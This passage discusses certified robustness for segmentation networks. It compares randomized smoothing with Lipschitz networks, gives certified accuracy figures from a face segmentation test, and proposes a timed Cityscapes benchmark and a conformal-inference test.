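Smoothing is the only one of the three methods that covers every attack in the ball and works with any network. It needs only the network's outputs, so a hospital could certify a model whose supplier keeps the weights secret. It also works with transformers, which the Lipschitz design excludes, and with better networks as soon as they appear.

This freedom has limits, because the network still has to be accurate on noisy inputs. The face segmentation test in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* used a network trained without noise. Ordinary smoothing had a certified accuracy of 94% at σ = 0.02 and 93% at σ = 0.05, but the radii were only 0.013 and 0.034. Accuracy collapsed at high noise levels, so to certify against larger attacks the user has to retrain the network or add a denoiser.

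### A benchmark to settle the dispute

A fair test of smoothing against Lipschitz networks would fix the images, the graphics card and the time allowed per image, and use the best network for each method. On full-size Cityscapes scenes, the time limits might be 0.1, 1, 10 and 60 seconds, with attack sizes from 0.1 to 0.82. SegCertify would look up its p-values in a table and could use any image scale, and the Lipschitz network would be trained separately for each attack size. The test would measure each method's guaranteed number of correct pixels, guaranteed IoU for people, accuracy without an attack, and number of pixels certified individually.

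If the Lipschitz networks matched smoothing at 60 seconds, hundreds of runs would be hard to justify for anyone able to train a new network. The runs would be reasonable for any task that can wait 10 seconds if smoothing already led by then.

Conformal inference should have a separate test that runs an ordinary network and a smoothed one on the same randomly disturbed samples. The benchmark should also attack the pixels that the conformal method labels as robust, using perturbations of the same length. The share of these pixels whose predicted class changes would show how much of the gap between 0.08% and 39% comes from excluding adversarial perturbations.
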